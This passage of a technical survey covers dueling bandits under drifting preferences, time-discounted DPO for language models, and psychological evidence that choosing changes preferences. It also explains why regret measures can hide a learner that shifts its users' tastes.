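Weighted scores remove a restriction on the shape of preferences, but METABOSSE's proof, like ANACONDA's, still requires the drift to be exogenous, so the replays must not change the user's preferences.

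### A score for each option that changes over time

A preference matrix for 1,000 options has 499,500 separate probabilities, and any of them may drift. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, greatly reduces the number of unknowns. It gives each option a reward r and sets the chance that option y beats option z to

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

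A lead of 1 in reward gives a 73% chance of winning, and equal rewards give 50%. In the time-varying version the rewards depend on t. Researchers often assume that r is the inner product of a list of d known features and an unknown parameter vector θ_t, which describes the user's current taste. Only d numbers then drift, and data about one option help to predict choices between others. The total drift is the path length of the parameter,

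V_θ = Σ_t ‖θ_{t+1} − θ_t‖.

In exchange, the model imposes a ranking in every round, so it cannot represent cycles.

### Non-Stationary DPO

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply this model to training language models on human preferences. The training data consist of prompts, each with two answers and a record of which one somebody preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, adjusts the model so that the preferred answers become more likely. It treats the quantity

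τ log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

as the reward of answer y to prompt x. Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before this training, and τ controls how far the two may diverge. DPO gives a comparison from three years ago as much influence as one from yesterday.

Non-Stationary DPO multiplies each comparison's term in the training loss by a factor that shrinks with age. If T is the present and comparison i dates from time t_i, the loss is

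−Σ_i γ^(T − t_i − 1) log σ(r(x_i,y_i) − r(x_i,z_i)),

where y_i is the preferred answer, z_i the other one, and γ a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight about every 13.5 time steps. As γ approaches 1, the method turns into ordinary DPO.

The choice of γ involves a trade-off. A low value discards useful data and leaves the estimate noisy, while a high value keeps comparisons that no longer reflect current taste. The theorem by Son and colleagues sets

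γ = 1 − √(V_θ/(dT)).

With d = 8, T = 100 and V_θ = 2, this gives 0.95. The trained model's expected reward at time T is then below the best model's by at most order d · V_θ^(1/2) · n^(−1/4), up to logarithms, where n is the number of comparisons. Methods for fixed preferences achieve a gap of order n^(−1/2).

The theorem assumes that:

- the logarithm of each answer's probability is linear in known features, apart from a normalizing term, and the features and parameters are bounded;
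- somebody knows an upper limit on V_θ in advance;
- the original model produces answers varied enough to cover every direction in the feature space;
- every time step contributes a similar number of comparisons.

Real language models do not satisfy the first assumption exactly. The second requires the same kind of advance knowledge that DEX3.S needs. If preferences drift at a steady rate, V_θ grows in proportion to T, and the bound no longer shrinks as data accumulate.

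The algorithm learns from a fixed dataset, without choosing any comparisons, and produces a single model. The theorem bounds that model's shortfall at time T, not the regret accumulated over time, as an online result would. Son and colleagues write that the approach could easily be adapted to online learning, but they analyze only the offline case.

### Tests with simulated drift

In a synthetic test, Son and colleagues generated 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. The true parameter stayed constant for the first third, rotated to a new value during the second, and then stayed there. Ordinary DPO predicted preferences at step 101 least accurately. Non-Stationary DPO did about as well as a version that discarded old data, but needed fewer training steps. Final accuracy was similar for γ between 0.5 and 0.9.

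The other experiments fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In one, preferences on global issues moved gradually from those of survey respondents in the United States to those in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-Stationary DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore time. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference.

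To simulate sudden changes, Son and colleagues labeled the data with one automated judge before a certain date and another after it. Their method outperformed ordinary DPO by up to 20 percentage points when the change was recent and reversed most of the labels. With milder changes or none, the two methods performed about equally.

These results show that discounting old data can help when it contradicts new data, but the drift was artificial. In the experiments that switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, the researchers also used the true date of the switch to set γ. Their formula gives about 0.91 for a switch at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. A developer who did not know the date would have to estimate it.

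The training loss does not depend on why preferences changed. If earlier models had influenced the people who supplied the comparisons, discounting could still help estimate what those people want now. But the theorem treats the path of θ_t as given and covers it only up to time T, so it does not cover how the new model will affect its users' preferences.

### Online learning with drifting parameters

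Nobody appears to have published a dynamic regret bound for linear or contextual dueling bandits with a finite set of arms and a drifting parameter. In contextual dueling bandits, the available options or their features depend on the situation, such as the user's search query.

Earlier work on preference matrices gives a bound for a small, fixed set of options. The logistic function's slope never exceeds 1/4. If the feature vectors have length at most 1, two of them differ by at most 2, so moving θ_t by some distance changes any winning probability by at most half that distance. V_T is therefore at most V_θ/2. Since the Bradley-Terry model satisfies SST and STI, METASWIFT has regret of order (K·V_θ)^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √(KT), up to logarithms. The bound is useful for ten films but not for thousands of products, because it grows with K and does not use the features.

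The BEXP3 algorithm in *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* uses features and allows the parameter θ_t to change arbitrarily in every round. The model sets P_t(a,b), the probability that a beats b in round t, to 1/2 plus the inner product of θ_t and a feature vector for the pair. It permits cycles of preference because the features belong to pairs and not to single arms. Each duel yields a rough estimate of θ_t, and hence of every arm's Borda score.

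BEXP3's expected regret is of order (d log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3). With K = 1,000 arms, d = 10 features and T = 1,000,000 rounds, that is about 41,000, compared with 100,000 for K^(1/3) T^(2/3), the rate without features. This is static regret, because the benchmark is the single arm with the highest total Borda score. The experiments also used fixed preferences, so they do not test the algorithm under drift.

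Researchers have made more progress with numerical rewards. *Regret Bounds for Generalized Linear Bandits under Parameter Drift* (2021) found an error in the analysis of three earlier methods for linear rewards, whose regret bounds should have grown like T^(3/4), not T^(2/3). *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) reaches the best possible dependence on T and path length, up to logarithms, by treating drift within each block of rounds as an error in the model. Its analysis lets the available options depend on what happened earlier but assumes that the parameter's path does not.

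The outcome of a duel resembles the feedback in *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026), where the expected reward is a known function of the features and the drifting parameter. For a duel, the features can be the difference between the two options' features, and the reward can be a win for the left option. But an algorithm that maximized this reward would show the best option on the left and the worst on the right. Strong regret penalizes showing the bad option, so a dueling algorithm needs a different rule for choosing pairs.

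### Choosing from a continuous range

The closest published online result concerns options that form a continuous range, such as the settings of a recommendation system. In *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026) assume that each round has a convex, possibly linear, loss function over these settings, and that the user is more likely to choose the setting with the lower loss.

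The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It picks a random direction and shows two settings, one on either side of its current position at a small distance δ.
2. It treats the user's choice as a rough estimate of which way is downhill.
3. It moves in that direction.

Nobody knows in advance how fast the best setting will move, so the algorithm runs several copies with different step sizes and shifts weight toward those that do well. All the copies learn from the same duel.

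Let C be the path length of the moving benchmark and D the diameter of the set of settings. If we ignore constants, the regret is at most

√(T(1 + C/D))/δ + δT.

The first term is large when δ is small, because a choice between two nearly identical settings gives little information. The second is the regret from showing settings away from the current position. Setting δ to about T^(−1/4) gives a bound of order T^(3/4) √(1 + C/D). The algorithm does not need C as an input.

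A learner that knew C could choose a larger δ when the benchmark moves a lot, which would reduce the factor √(1 + C/D) to (1 + C/D)^(1/4). For C/D = 15, the factor would fall from 4 to 2. With one duel per round, the learner can't try several values of δ at once, because each value requires showing the user a different pair.

The bound holds for any benchmark path that does not depend on the learner's random choices. When the best setting jumps around but the user barely cares, one can therefore compare the learner with a slower path and add that path's small extra loss. Lu and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Shiyin Lu and co-authors on ranking search results with a similar T^(3/4) rate. That paper measured regret by the chance of losing to the best option, while the 2026 result uses the loss itself.

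The adversary in the 2026 paper is oblivious, so the model does not cover a user whose taste shifts toward the settings they are shown. Such a user's later loss functions would depend on the algorithm's random directions.

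## Evidence that being shown options changes what people choose

The proofs for ANACONDA and METABOSSE fail if the duels alter the user's preferences, so it matters whether this happens to real people and how strongly. A film recommender's user might tire of comedies after watching many, like a film more because they picked it, or come to like a title because they often see it listed. The last two could happen even if the user watched nothing.

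### Ratings after repeated consumption

Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, tested whether people's preferences stay fixed in a bandit setting. Crowdworkers in the United States each read 50 comic strips in under half an hour and rated every strip from 1 to 9. The strips came from five series, which served as the arms: a family comic, an office comic, a gag comic, a conservative political comic and a liberal one. Of the 360 people who finished, 316 passed the attention checks.

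The main test compared two groups who read the same strips in different orders. One group of 40 people cycled through the five series ten times. The other group, of 38 people, read ten strips from one series, then ten from the next, and so on. If ratings do not depend on what came before, each series should have the same average rating in both groups, apart from chance. The researchers shuffled participants between the groups 10,000 times to see how large a difference chance could produce.

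Readers rated three series significantly higher when they alternated between series: the liberal comic by 0.57 points, the conservative one by 0.45 and the family one by 0.29. The other two differences were small enough to be due to chance. People who read comics daily rated strips 0.39 to 0.69 points higher in blocks, while less frequent readers rated them 0.55 to 1.47 points higher when alternating.

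The evidence is probably weaker than these figures suggest. Some people rate everything highly, and a few of them in one group could raise that group's average for all five series. The published confidence intervals do not account for this because they are based on resampling single ratings instead of people. Participants' average ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, which implies a standard error of more than 0.2 points for a typical series. The difference for the liberal comic would then be at most about 2.5 standard errors, and the difference for the family comic little more than one standard error.

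General boredom, which would depend on how many strips people had read rather than which ones, could also explain some of the differences. Reading in blocks puts some series early and others late, so if boredom lowered all later ratings equally, it would help the early series and hurt the late ones without changing anyone's total. The average total was 316.5 with alternation and 301.6 with blocks, but that gap could be chance. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that ratings can shift within half an hour, but it doesn't settle whether the earlier recommendations caused the shift. It also measured enjoyment after reading and didn't ask anyone to compare two strips.

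### Does choosing change preferences?

Psychologists have studied this question since 1956, when Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, then rate them all again. They typically rate the chosen item higher the second time and the rejected one lower, a pattern called spreading. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uncomfortable about having rejected something good and revise their opinions to match their choice.

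Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the ratings of the chosen and rejected items would spread apart after a choice even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are noisy, so people rarely like two items equally even when they rate them the same. The item they choose is probably the one they liked more all along. Their first ratings likely understated how much they liked that item and overstated how much they liked the other, and their second ratings tend to correct both errors.

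In a 2007 experiment, four-year-olds chose between two items they had rated equally, then between the item they had rejected and a third they had rated the same. They picked the previously rejected item only 37% of the time, and the researchers concluded that rejecting it had made it less attractive. But if a child chooses A over B because of fixed tastes, only three rankings of A, B and C are possible, and C beats B in two of them. If the three rankings are equally likely, children with fixed tastes would pick B a third of the time. A recommender's records can show the same pattern, because a user who has chosen A over B is more likely to choose C over B, even if that user's tastes never change.

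Chen and Risen measured the size of this effect with 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints twice. Half of them chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth before ranking them all again, and the other half made this choice after the second ranking, when it could no longer affect the result. The two prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places when the choice came first and 1.75 when it came last, a difference that was not significant. In a second study, 100 students knew that they would receive the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places when the choice came first and 0.94 when it came last, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.06). The artifact therefore accounted for about 80% of the movement in the first study and half in the second.

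Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015) that the theorem Chen and Risen used to support their objection is wrong as stated, though it holds in a special case. But the control-group results do not depend on the theorem. Izuma and Murayama also reproduced the artifact in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (2013), using a simulation in which true preferences never changed.

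Later experiments suggest that choosing does change preferences, but less than psychologists had believed. They usually report the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Izuma and Murayama combined four experiments that dealt with the artifact and found d = 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of uncorrected experiments. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found d = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). At d = 0.40, a person who has made the choice shows more spreading than a person in the control condition about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if choosing had no effect.

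One way to avoid the artifact is to give people a choice that cannot reflect their existing preferences. In an experiment that Izuma and Murayama review, participants believed they were choosing between vacation destinations that flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen showed only nonsense letters. Afterwards, they gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen. Ratings did not change when a computer made the choice. The effect was only marginally significant.

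There is little evidence on how long such changes last. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes two older experiments that did not correct for the artifact. In one, the ratings of chosen and rejected books stayed apart for at least 30 minutes. In the other, changes in the ratings of jobs had disappeared after 90 minutes.

### Effects on later pairwise choices

Most of these experiments measured ratings or rankings. For a dueling bandit, the question is whether choosing an option changes its chance of winning the next duel. Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested this in *Does choice change preferences?* (2021), using a preregistered online experiment with real payouts. In the first stage, 718 participants chose one lottery from each of several pairs, each pairing a target with an alternative that was plainly better or plainly worse. A random draw determined which kind of alternative each participant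 saw, so choosing or rejecting the target revealed nothing about the person's tastes. In the second stage, participants chose between each of the same eight targets and a new lottery.

The analysis covered the 586 people who never picked a plainly worse lottery. Those who had earlier chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times out of 8 on average, compared with 6.02 times for those who had rejected them. The estimated effect on the chance that a target is picked is 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7 points. That rules out an effect of five points per duel but not one of one or two points. The experiment could have missed an effect like the one in the earlier documentary example, where one point per showing was enough to reverse the user's preference. Tastes may also change less for lotteries with stated odds than for films.

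The same experiment tested for the mere exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after seeing them. Robert Zajonc described the effect in 1968, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic note that other researchers have replicated it in many domains. In this experiment, however, a separate group who had never seen the target lotteries picked them an average of 6.06 times out of 8, about as often as everyone else. This was a weak test, because the other participants had seen each target only once before.

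In a dueling bandit, exposure would make the user more likely to choose either of the two arms shown over arms they haven't seen, but it might not change the gap between the two. Choosing an arm would strengthen the user's preference for it over the loser, so an early lead could reinforce itself.

*Do Choices Affect Preferences?* also reports no effect of choice in an experiment where participants compared the items directly. But the experiment most like a dueling bandit did find changes. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed data from 30 people who each made 210 choices between two snacks. Participants had first stated how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, up to $3. They chose what they would like to eat after the session, so eating cannot explain changes during it.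 When the same pair came up twice, people were less likely to repeat their choice if more trials had passed in between.

To describe these changes, the researchers raised a snack's value by a fixed amount each time it won and lowered it by the same amount each time it lost. The amount that best fitted a person's choices averaged $0.18, so one duel shifted the difference between the two snacks' values by an average of $0.36 in the winner's favor. The adjusted values also predicted how long people took to decide, although the researchers had not used decision times to set them.

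These adjustments might only correct inaccurate initial prices, which is Chen and Risen's objection in another form. Zylberberg and colleagues therefore also applied them in reverse order, from the last choice to the first. If the true values never changed, both directions should fit equally well, but the actual order fitted better. They found the same in a second set of data but not in a third, where participants alternated between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less. The better fit is evidence that the values changed, but it does not show that the duels caused the change, because tastes that drifted for outside reasons would probably produce the same result.

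Zylberberg and colleagues propose a model in which people work out a snack's value while they consider it, and the value drifts a little each time. A snack tends to win when its value has drifted upward, and it keeps some of the increase until its next duel. Choices simulated from this model show the same apparent boost for winners, so the researchers do not conclude that winning makes a snack more attractive. If the model is right, the drift is still endogenous, because a snack's value changes only when the learner shows it, but the direction of the change is largely random.

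### Changed, constructed and noisy answers

A person can give inconsistent answers for several reasons. Their preference may have changed, meaning that what they like has shifted lastingly. They may have constructed a preference by forming a judgment on the spot from whatever came to mind, as in the snack model. Or their answer may be noisy because they were tired, inattentive or had no real opinion.

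Researchers have begun to ask whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgments of their answers, captures genuine preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two collections of ratings on 100-point scales. In one, they found 683 cases where the same person had rated nearly identical material twice, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In the other collection, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

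The researchers also classified 44 inconsistent ratings of the same material. They judged that 25 reflected no real opinion, 14 a constructed preference, four a misunderstanding of the task, and one a real but unsettled view. This classification relies heavily on the content being rated. For example, a greeting gives people little basis for a preference, while a question about a celebrity's character can bring different considerations to mind. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether someone changed their mind between ratings.

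Such inconsistency does not always average out. In the harm data, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the rest, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores may come from the scale, because a rater who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

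Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions might push many raters' pairwise choices in the same direction. Suppose rested raters prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, but exhausted raters do so only 30% of the time. If each group supplies half the data, A wins 45% of its duels with B, and collecting more data under the same conditions will not correct this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to test for the effect but have not yet measured it.

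The rate at which people repeat their answers cannot separate these explanations. If a user's fixed chance of choosing A over B is 80%, two independent answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A user who answers without any noise but has changed their mind about 32% of pairs will show the same agreement. Other comparisons are more informative:

| | Ask again soon | Reword the question | Vary the earlier duels at random |
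|---|---|---|---|
| Changed by earlier duels | same answer | little effect | later choices differ |
| Constructed | often the same answer | answer may shift | later choices may differ briefly |
| Noisy | answer varies by chance | no consistent effect | no consistent effect |

These differences also determine which models fit. The preference matrix already allows for noise, since its entries are probabilities. Tiredness that depends only on the number of duels can make those probabilities drift, but this drift is exogenous, meaning that it doesn't depend on which options the learner shows. Constructed preferences can drift exogenously or in response to the options shown. For example, hunger may make somebody favor filling snacks whatever the learner shows, while a picture of French fries may remind them that they want something salty and so affect their next few choices.

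To measure endogenous drift in a dueling bandit, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different long sequences of duels, then give everyone the same final pairs. Alós-Ferrer and Granic used this design with only one earlier choice per target. Leqi and colleagues randomized the order of 50 comics but collected ratings instead of choices between pairs. Neither experiment measured how far hundreds of duels can move a preference, so researchers who model this drift have to assume its size.

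## What regret means when the user reacts to the learner

If the duels shape the user's preferences, standard regret is hard to interpret, because its benchmark uses only the preferences that occurred during the run. Arora and colleagues studied this problem for ordinary bandits, where each action has a numerical loss between 0 and 1.

### A benchmark that nobody could reach

Arora and colleagues let the loss in round t depend on everything the learner has done so far, written f_t(x_1, …, x_t). Standard regret against a fixed action y is then the expected value of

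Σ_t [f_t(x_1, …, x_{t−1}, x_t) − f_t(x_1, …, x_{t−1}, y)].

The second term replaces the current action with y but keeps the learner's own history. Summed over all rounds, it is the loss of a player who secretly plays y every time while the environment reacts to what the learner plays. This benchmark is sensible if the environment is oblivious, because the history then makes no difference, but otherwise it describes a situation that could never happen.

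Suppose a user tires of whatever they have seen most, and the learner has shown them comedies for a month. Standard regret measures how well a documentary would have done with the user now that they are weary of comedies. It does not account for what they would have wanted after a month of documentaries.

A learner can also exploit the definition of regret by making all actions equally good or bad. Suppose that after one particular action, every action in the next round has a loss of 1. A learner that keeps repeating this action does as badly as possible, but so does every benchmark, so its regret stays below a constant. In the dueling setting, a learner can do the same by making the user indifferent between actions. Once all the gaps are zero, no choice adds regret, whether the user has come to like all the actions or none of them.

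### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead, which gives the benchmark its own history:

E[Σ_t f_t(x_1, …, x_t)] − min_y Σ_t f_t(y, …, y).

The second sum is what the learner would have lost if it had played y from the start and the environment had reacted to y. The two definitions agree if the environment is oblivious.

Policy regret is more meaningful but much harder to keep low. For any algorithm, there is an environment in which policy regret grows linearly with the number of rounds, T. Suppose the algorithm plays action y in the first round with probability p > 0. In this environment, every loss is 0 unless the algorithm plays y first, in which case every action has a loss of 1 in every later round. The algorithm's expected loss is p(T − 1), while repeating any other action would have given a total loss of 0. With ten actions, at least one has p ≥ 0.1, so the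 policy regret over a million rounds can be about 100,000. Standard regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss in any given round.

This environment doesn't carry over directly to duels. If a round has a Condorcet winner, the learner can avoid any loss by dueling that arm against itself, so the environment must also make the winner hard to find. The following dueling version, which is not in the 2012 paper, does this. Take two arms, and let arm 1 be the one the learner is more likely to put on the left in the first duel. If the learner puts arm 1 on the left, a fair coin decides in each later round which arm is certain to beat the other. Otherwise, arm 2 always beats arm 1. With probability at least 1/2, the learner then has an expected loss of 1/4 in each later round, while dueling arm 2 against itself from the start would have led to no loss. The learner's policy regret is therefore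 at least (T − 1)/8, or about 1,250 over 10,000 rounds.

Arora and colleagues also describe an environment designed to make EXP3 perform badly. It copies EXP3's calculations and sets each arm's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 gives it. These probabilities become equal over time, so with K arms EXP3 keeps losing about 1/K per round. If a learner stuck to one arm, that arm's calculated probability and loss would both fall, so the learner's total loss would grow more slowly than T.

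### Environments with a short memory

Positive results require limits on how long past actions can affect the loss. An environment has memory m if the loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. For example, a penalty for switching arms requires a memory of 1.

For this case Arora and colleagues convert existing algorithms using mini-batches. The algorithm chooses an arm, plays it for τ rounds in a row, and then learns from the average loss as if it had played a single round. After the first m rounds of a batch, the environment remembers nothing but the current arm. The remaining losses are exactly those of a learner that had played this arm forever. Each batch therefore has at most m misleading rounds. If the original algorithm has standard regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

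τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches have fewer misleading rounds but let the algorithm update less often. For EXP3 the best balance, when m is unknown, gives a bound of about

(m + 1)(7K ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

With ten arms and a million rounds, the batches last about 18 rounds and the bound is about 54,400 × (m + 1). That is about 109,000 for m = 1 and 598,000 for m = 10, out of a possible million. A learner that knows m = 10 can use batches of 135 rounds instead, which reduces the bound to about 222,000. A learner that knows m can also ignore the first m losses in each batch, and then the original algorithm needs a guarantee only against oblivious environments.

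The method also works when the benchmark may switch arms up to s times, which brings policy regret closer to dynamic regret. Using EXP3.S, an older algorithm for ordinary bandits with switching benchmarks, Arora and colleagues obtain a bound of about (m + 1)(7Ks log(KT))^(1/3) T^(2/3). They did not know whether T^(2/3) was the best possible rate. In 2014 Ofer Dekel and three co-authors proved that it is, up to logarithmic factors, even if the environment reacts only by adding a loss each time the learner switches arms.

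Mini-batches are hard to use for duels for two reasons. A learner can show the same pair for τ rounds, but the outcomes measure only how the two arms compare, not how far either falls short of the best arm, which is the loss the method has to average. Assuming a short memory also rules out lasting changes of taste. If a user comes to prefer documentaries after 21 showings and never changes back, the memory is as long as the run.

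### When only the number of showings matters

Playing one arm forever is often a poor benchmark when the user reacts to the learner. In *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, Malik, Li and Singh (2022) give an example with two arms, where an arm has a loss of 0 if the learner did not play it in the previous round and 1 if it did. A learner that plays the same arm for T rounds has a total loss of T − 1 and no regret against constant sequences, even though alternating between the arms would have given a total loss of 0.

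They therefore study complete policy regret, which compares the learner with the best of all possible sequences of actions. Without further restrictions, no learner can keep this regret low. If the losses also change unpredictably for outside reasons, the learner can match the best sequence only by luck. Even when the losses follow fixed rules, the best sequence can take too long to find. Suppose a low loss requires first playing a secret sequence of m − 1 actions. With two arms, finding that sequence takes on the order of 2^m rounds, or about a million for m = 20.

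In a tallying bandit, the average loss of arm x is an unknown but fixed function h_x(n), where n is the number of times the learner has played x in the last m rounds, including the current one. The order of actions within those rounds doesn't matter. Because the count includes the current round, the oblivious case is m = 1 here, but m = 0 in the 2012 paper. The functions can take any shape, so a film can become more enjoyable over the first few showings and then tiresome. Malik and colleagues have recommender systems in mind, and they defend the limited window by citing psychological research on forgetting.

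Because of this restriction, a tallying bandit has only mK unknown values, or 100 when K = m = 10. A general method that tracks every possible recent history would have K^m cases to learn, or ten billion. If the feedback contains no noise, the learner can try each arm at each count, record the losses and then plan the best sequence. For noisy feedback, Malik and colleagues give an algorithm whose complete policy regret is of order mK√T, up to logarithms, and prove that no algorithm can do better than order √(mKT). For K = m = 10 and a million rounds, these formulas give 100,000 and 10,000.

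The √T rate is better than mini-batching's T^(2/3) rate, even though the benchmark is stronger, because the functions h_x never change. All the drift in this model comes from the learner. In a dueling version, P(a,b) would have to depend on the counts of both arms, and the learner would again observe a winner instead of a loss.

### Which tracking algorithms allow for a user who reacts

Saha and Gupta do not discuss users who react to the duels, but their proofs for DEX3.P and DEX3.S cover such users. Each step conditions on everything before round t and averages over the random choice of arms in that round. This works as long as P_t is fixed before the players draw their arms, whether it depends on the season or on earlier duels.

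The benchmark can depend on the learner too. The theorem for DEX3.S holds for any sequence of arms with S stretches, and Saha and Gupta suggest using the arm that would have done best in each stretch against the arms shown. Their proof fixes the boundaries of the stretches in advance. If the duels influence when preferences switch, the error estimates must hold for every possible stretch at once. There are fewer than T² possible stretches, so this requirement only enlarges the logarithm.

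Tuning is harder now because S depends on the run, but an upper limit on S is enough. If S stays below S₀ and the learner uses S₀ for tuning, the bound is √(S₀KT). Without such a limit, the weaker bound S√(KT) applies.

A guarantee about standard regret still holds when the user reacts to the learner. In each stretch, the learner does nearly as well as the best arm would have done given the user's actual preferences, which the duels had influenced. The bound doesn't account for how those preferences would have changed under other duels.

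The analysis of Borda-DEX3.S, the variant for Borda scores, has the same structure. The argument also seems to apply to Versatile-DB's bound for changing preferences, since that algorithm likewise consists of two players that can each handle an adaptive opponent.

Kleine Buening and Saha's proof for ANACONDA fails if the replays change the user's preferences. The elimination tests still work because they also condition on the past, and the algorithm still restarts at most once each time the winner changes.

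But the problem is more than a gap in the proof, as the earlier example of a user who tires of comedies shows once we add numbers. (That example is not from their paper.) Suppose there are ten films. The comedy beats each of the others by a gap of 0.1, unless it has appeared in the last 100 duels, when it loses to each by 0.1. The thriller beats the remaining eight by 0.05, and those eight are evenly matched.

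ANACONDA soon eliminates the comedy. Each replay brings it back, but showing it once puts the user off it for 100 duels, so it loses again. The schedule starts about 4.8√T replays in T rounds, and each causes at most two winner switches, so S_CW is at most about 10√T and the bound K√(S_CW·T) grows like T^(3/4), up to logarithms. But in a long run the comedy is absent most of the time, and while absent it would beat everything the learner shows. The true dynamic regret is about 0.1 per round, so it eventually exceeds the bound.

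These preferences satisfy both SST and STI. METASWIFT by Suk and Agarwal uses the same replay probabilities, so it would apparently also fail against the same user.

The three algorithms by Kolpaczki and colleagues assume that preferences stay constant over stretches of duels. If a user's preferences shift a little after every duel, the number of stretches, M, could be as large as T. The smallest gap g, which Beat the Winner Reset needs, would also shrink. If a preference passes from one arm to another in steps of 0.001, the gap must at some point be 0.0005 or less, which makes the factor 1/g² in the bound at least 4 million.

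| Algorithm | How preferences arise in the analysis | Guarantee if they depend on past duels |
|---|---|---|
| DEX3.P, DEX3.S, Borda-DEX3.S | settled before each draw of arms | holds, as standard regret |
| Versatile-DB | any sequence | seems to hold for a fixed benchmark arm |
| REX3 | utilities fixed before the first round | not covered |
| Beat the Winner Reset, Monitored Dueling Bandits, DETECT | constant stretches, independent outcomes | not covered |
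| ANACONDA | independent of the replays | can fail |
| METASWIFT | same replay schedule as ANACONDA | apparently can fail |
| METABOSSE | independent of the replays | not covered |
| MetaDueling | chosen without regard to past duels | not covered |

### Treating the change as corruption

Another model treats unwanted changes as corruption. An adversary falsifies some of the outcomes, and the learner still has to find the arm that wins under the original preferences. The adversary can use its limited budget more effectively if it sees each pair before acting, because it can save the budget for duels that include the true winner. An adversary that must act before the learner draws a pair may waste some of its budget on duels that never take place.

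The earlier bound for Versatile-DB rises by 2C if the tampering adds up to C, so it suits a user whose preferences change only briefly. Suppose the documentary's chance of beating the comedy rises from 0.30 to 0.51 for 1,000 rounds and then falls back. C is then 210, which adds 420 to the bound. If the change lasts for a million rounds, C is 210,000 and the bound rises by 420,000, while the largest possible regret over those rounds is 500,000.

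A corruption model also measures regret against the user's original preferences, so a learner incurs regret for following a lasting change in taste.

### How much drift the duels can cause

The DEX3.S bound in terms of total variation, V_T, still holds if preferences react to the learner, but V_T may become very large. The calculation below applies Saha and Gupta's formula to a case they do not consider.

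Suppose each duel can move an entry of the preference matrix by up to e. Over T rounds V_T can then reach about eT, and the bound V_T^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3) becomes

(eK)^(1/3) T.

This bound is linear in T. With ten arms and e = 0.0001, it allows a regret of 0.1 per round, however long the run. With e = 0.01 it allows 0.46, which is almost no guarantee, since regret can never exceed 0.5 per round. Even the smaller figure is too low, because it leaves out the constants and logarithms in the proof, which multiply it by more than 50 for 100,000 rounds and 95% confidence.

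The proof also assumes that within a short block of rounds, one fixed arm does nearly as well as the changing winner against every opponent. This follows from a small V_T if preferences satisfy the general identifiability condition, under which each round's winner does at least as well as any other arm against every opponent.

The regret bound is better if every preference moves in only one direction. Each entry can then change by at most 1 in total, and ten arms form 45 pairs, so V_T cannot exceed 45. The learner can use this limit to set its parameters without knowing anything about the user. Leaving out constants and logarithms again, the bound is about 7.7 T^(2/3), which is 0.077 per round over a million rounds and 0.0077 over a billion. The bound per round therefore becomes small in the long run if users keep the tastes they acquire. Linear growth requires preferences that keep moving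 back and forth, as when a user repeatedly tires of a film and then misses it.

### Low regret after changing the user's mind

Low regret can still hide a large change in the user's preferences. In another constructed example, there are two arms, and the user at first prefers arm 1 by a gap of 0.1. Each duel that includes arm 2 lowers this gap by 0.001, until arm 2 leads by 0.1. The learner duels arm 2 against itself in every round.

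Its dynamic regret is 0.1 in the first round, 0.099 in the second, and so on down to 0.001 in the hundredth, for a total of 5.05. After that, arm 2 is at least as popular as arm 1, so the total stops growing, however long the run lasts.

Policy regret leads to almost the same conclusion. If the learner had always shown arm 1, the user would have kept their original taste and the loss would have been zero, so the difference between the two histories is again 5.05. Policy regret accounts for the user's reaction, but the loss in each history depends on what the user prefers in that history, and in both the user ends up seeing their favorite.

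This problem need not arise in the ordinary bandits of Arora and colleagues, because a loss of 1 can mean the same thing in every history, whereas a preference gap has no such fixed meaning. The learner's score must use one standard for all states of the user if it is to reflect the change. The table shows the total regret over a million rounds under three standards.

| Standard | Always arm 1 | Always arm 2 |
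|---|---|---|
| The user's current preferences | 0 | 5 |
| The original preferences (arm 1 ahead by 0.1) | 0 | 100,000 |
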